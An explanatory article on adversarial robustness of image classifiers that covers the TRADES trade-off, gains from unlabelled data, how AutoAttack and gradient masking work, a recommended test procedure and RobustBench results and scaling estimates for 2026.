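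More data cannot remove the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy if a perturbation changes the correct answer. In Zhang and colleagues' example of ten alternating bands, every input lies within ε of the other class, so no classifier can be accurate both with and without an attack. The trade-off can also arise when the family of models is too simple to include a classifier that is accurate in both cases. Neural networks that fit their training images perfectly under attack probably don't have that problem.

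CIFAR-10 has a limited conflict of the first kind. Bartoldson and colleagues had GPT-4 and three members of their team classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled class. In 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had made the image recognisably look like something else.

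Those 727 images are 7% of the test set. A classifier that agreed with people on all of them would be marked wrong under attack, and training a classifier to keep the original labels would teach it false ones. This limits the robust accuracy a classifier can reach while agreeing with people, but most of the current shortfall has other causes.

### What β changes

Raising β, the weight of the stability term in the TRADES loss, moves the decision boundary further from the training images but causes the classifier to misclassify some of them. If β is zero, TRADES is the same as ordinary training.

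Three supervised networks illustrate the choice. The first column is the clean error, and the second is the share of test images that the network classified correctly until an attack changed the prediction. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) is the source of the figures for the last two networks.

| Network | Clean error | Correct, then changed by attack |
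|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.8% | 94.4% |
| PGD training | 12.9% | 43.1% |
| TRADES | 15.1% | 31.8% |

Suppose we multiply the second column by a weight, add the first, and pick the network with the lowest total. Ordinary training has the lowest total at weights below about 0.16, PGD training between 0.16 and 0.20, and TRADES above 0.20. At a weight of 1, the total is the robust error. These weights are not comparable with the usual β of 5 or 6, because TRADES adds up logarithms of probabilities instead of counting mistakes.

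The best β depends on the use. If attacks are rare, a lower value gives fewer mistakes overall. Developers can also adjust the balance after training by mixing the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one. According to Bunzel, such a mixture has the highest clean accuracy of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, at 95.2%.

### Unlabelled data can shift the whole curve

Changing β raises either clean or robust accuracy and lowers the other, so a method that raises both has improved the trade-off between them. Croce and Hein tested the following CIFAR-10 models under AutoAttack at the standard ℓ∞ radius.

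| Training method | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | None | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| PGD training, stopped early | None | 85.3% | 53.4% |
| Pre-training on ImageNet | Labelled | 87.1% | 54.9% |
| UAT++ | 200,000 unlabelled | 86.5% | 56.0% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 unlabelled | 89.7% | 59.5% |

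Robust self-training has higher robust accuracy and higher clean accuracy than every supervised model in the table. The networks differ in size, but Carmon and colleagues also retrained TRADES on a network with the same design as theirs, and it scored lower on both measures, which is good evidence that the method itself improves both.

The training method matters as well as the data. On the same 500,000 images, Carmon and colleagues' VAT-style training raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, which a higher β might also have done. UAT++ raised both, but only slightly when Uesato and colleagues used a network as deep as the TRADES one. Robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points under their strongest attack, and clean accuracy rose by 0.9 points.

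The baseline needs as much care as the new method. Uesato and colleagues retrained the method of Mądry and colleagues with a slightly deeper network and their own attack, and its robust accuracy rose from 44.5% to 47.1%. This gain required no new data and was about three times the 0.8 points gained from UAT++. Early stopping matters even more, bringing plain PGD training level with TRADES in the table.

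### How a weak attack misleads

Under a 20-step attack, the UAT++ network scored 62.2%, 5.1 points more than TRADES at 57.1%. Under the stronger MultiTargeted attack, the lead shrank to 0.8 points, with UAT++ at 53.4% and TRADES at 52.6%. The weaker attack overstated the robustness of both networks, but it overstated that of UAT++ by about twice as much, so most of the apparent advantage was an artefact of the test.

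A weak attack can also rank two models in the wrong order. The deepest UAT++ network scored 63.7% in a 20-step test, and robust self-training scored 63.1% in a similar one. Under AutoAttack, UAT++ scores 56.0% and robust self-training scores 59.5%. Carmon and colleagues had measured 62.5% for robust self-training with their own, more careful PGD attack, which is still 3 points above the AutoAttack score.

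Those errors were small for the period. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models that use no randomness, and for all but one they found lower robust accuracy than originally reported. For 13 models the difference was more than 10 points. One CIFAR-10 model fell from 66.9% to 26.9%, and an MNIST model fell from 64.3% to zero.

### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein traced many of the failures to the usual PGD attack's fixed step size and its use of the classification loss. The gradient of that loss shrinks as the network becomes more confident. If the network's raw scores for three classes are 200, 80 and 40, the probability of the second class is about 10⁻⁵², which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero too, so it gives PGD no direction in which to change the input. Dividing all the scores by 100 would restore the gradient without changing any predictions.

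In this state, the network has masked gradients, which means its gradients are of little use to an attack even though harmful perturbations exist nearby. One CIFAR-10 model with 81.3% clean accuracy still had 79.7% accuracy under an attack on the classification loss, but its true robust accuracy was at most 40.2%.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning.

1. Auto-PGD on the classification loss takes 100 steps. It starts with steps of twice the radius, and halves them and returns to the best point so far whenever progress stalls.
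2. Auto-PGD on a ratio of score differences runs the same procedure against each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
4. Square Attack makes up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients cannot stop it.

In its basic form, the second attack maximises

−(z_y − largest other score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

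where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 200, 80 and 40, this is −120/160 = −0.75. With scores of 2, 0.8 and 0.4 it is also −0.75, so inflating the scores gives no protection. The version aimed at a chosen wrong class changes the formula slightly.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using different attacks is important because each one fails badly on some models. On one network with 79.3% clean accuracy, FAB changed no correct predictions, while Square Attack cut accuracy to 20.4%.

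Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. Someone who knows how a particular defence works may be able to design a stronger attack against it.

### A test procedure

The following procedure covers the problems above.

1. Fix the norm and the radius before training, and use them for every model in the comparison.
2. Set aside part of the labelled training images for validation. Choose β, the learning rate and the stopping point on these, using a fast PGD attack. Count their labels when reporting how many labels the method needs.
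3. Train a supervised baseline with the same network, the same number of tuning trials and its own best stopping point.
4. Run PGD with many steps and several random starts on the test images, then AutoAttack. If the defence includes an unusual component, add an attack designed to get round it.
5. Check for masked gradients. An attack without gradients should not beat one that uses them, and extra steps should not make an attack weaker. Accuracy should fall to zero once the radius is large enough to erase the image.
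6. Count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Report clean and robust accuracy together, over several training runs if possible.

Uesato and colleagues followed much of this in 2019. They held out 10,000 training images for validation, ran a gradient-free attack, and plotted how the loss changed around test images. They found no sign that another attack would beat MultiTargeted, and AutoAttack later lowered their best score by only 0.3 points.

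Small differences in accuracy may be due to chance, even when the test is good. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points from the choice of images alone. Variation between training runs adds to this error.

### Networks trained with VAT

The robustness test in the 2017 VAT paper was much weaker. Miyato and colleagues trained one network with VAT and one without, computed label-free perturbations for each, and measured each network's error rate as the perturbations grew over a range of sizes they had chosen. These perturbations come from the same approximation that VAT uses in training. About half of them may point away from the decision boundary, so an attacker who knows the label would cause more errors.

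No PGD or AutoAttack score seems to have been published for a network trained with the original method, so its robust accuracy is unknown, but versions that other researchers adapted to ℓ∞ attacks give some idea. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their robust accuracy under PGD ranged from under 3% for Zhai and colleagues' version, trained with one short attack step, to 56.5% for Carmon and colleagues' version, trained with ten steps and more labels. AutoAttack would probably lower the higher figure by a few points, as it did for TRADES. The original method penalises changes in prediction along one approximate ℓ2 direction and does not train against ℓ∞ attacks, so its high clean accuracy is no reason to expect robustness at this radius.

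### The leading results in 2026

Bunzel compiled the RobustBench standings in July 2026. The newest models listed are from 2024, and the same method ranks first in all four categories.

| Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best clean accuracy, ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
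| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The ImageNet radius is half the usual CIFAR-10 radius, so the rows do not show which dataset is harder. Part of the gap between the robust models and the best ordinary models comes from differences in architecture. Where Bunzel could compare robust and ordinary networks with the same architecture, robust training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at the ℓ∞ radius and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

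The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ record builds on a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with the TRADES loss and β = 5. That network reached 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. They trained it on 500 million samples, counting repeats, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. On the ImageNet leaderboard, 29 of the 30 robust models used no extra training data, so it provides little evidence of what unlabelled images would add.

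*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3% without retraining the network. Just before each activation function, it replaces any value close to its channel's average with that average. Changes within that range then have no effect on the output, which blocks some perturbations but also makes the gradient zero there.

Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients, so the last 1.6 points are less certain than the rest. They designed an attack to avoid the blocked values and tried it on a ResNet-18, a much smaller network. Robust accuracy fell from 53.9% to 53.6%, still 2 points above the unmodified network's 51.6%. The gain also persisted under Square Attack. These results are encouraging, but they report no adaptive attack on the record-holding models. In the ResNet-18 experiments, they also chose the training epoch by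 its robust accuracy on the test set, which makes all those scores somewhat too high.

### What scaling studies predict

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in six years, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, often through very large models that industrial laboratories trained with large computing budgets. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far this could continue. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the test loss with

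L = A / N^a + B / D^b + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. A, B, a and b are fitted constants, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Better generated images lower both B and E.

The fit was useful at scales close to the experiments. It showed that the previous record-holding network was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same total compute, reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the older network, which has 267 million weights. With good generated images, the best use of ten times more compute is to make both the network and the training set about three times larger.

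At larger scales, the fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images as good as real ones. This is close to the 90.5% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people. Reaching it would take about 10³⁰ operations, which would keep 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024 running for 3,000 years.

The 10³⁰ figure is an extrapolation to almost a billion times the compute of their best model, so it could be wrong by a large factor. The human estimate is also rough, because it is based on three people and assumes that they would have correctly classified every image that the network got right. The prediction applies to one training method and one family of networks, so a better algorithm could change it. Still, the ambiguous images are an independent reason to expect a ceiling below 100%, and the curve suggests that adding compute to current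 methods is a very slow way to reach that ceiling.

### What one norm leaves untested

All these scores are for one kind of perturbation at one size. Amini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255. Before they modified it, the network had 49% robust accuracy at that radius and 12% at 16/255. Under ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5, it had 60%. The CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at the same ℓ2 radius, most of which were trained against ℓ2 attacks, had 66% to 73%.

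Performance can be far worse when a model is tested against many types of attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The models' worst-case accuracy over all the attacks was below random guessing.

Changes that people would notice, such as rotation, a covered patch or a different artistic style, fall outside these radii. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that adversarial fine-tuning made ResNet-50 networks better at handling changes in structure but not changes in colour. On average, ten times more training data lowered the attacks' success rate by about 3.2%, and a model ten times larger lowered it by about 13.4%. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets did better than models trained on much larger ones.
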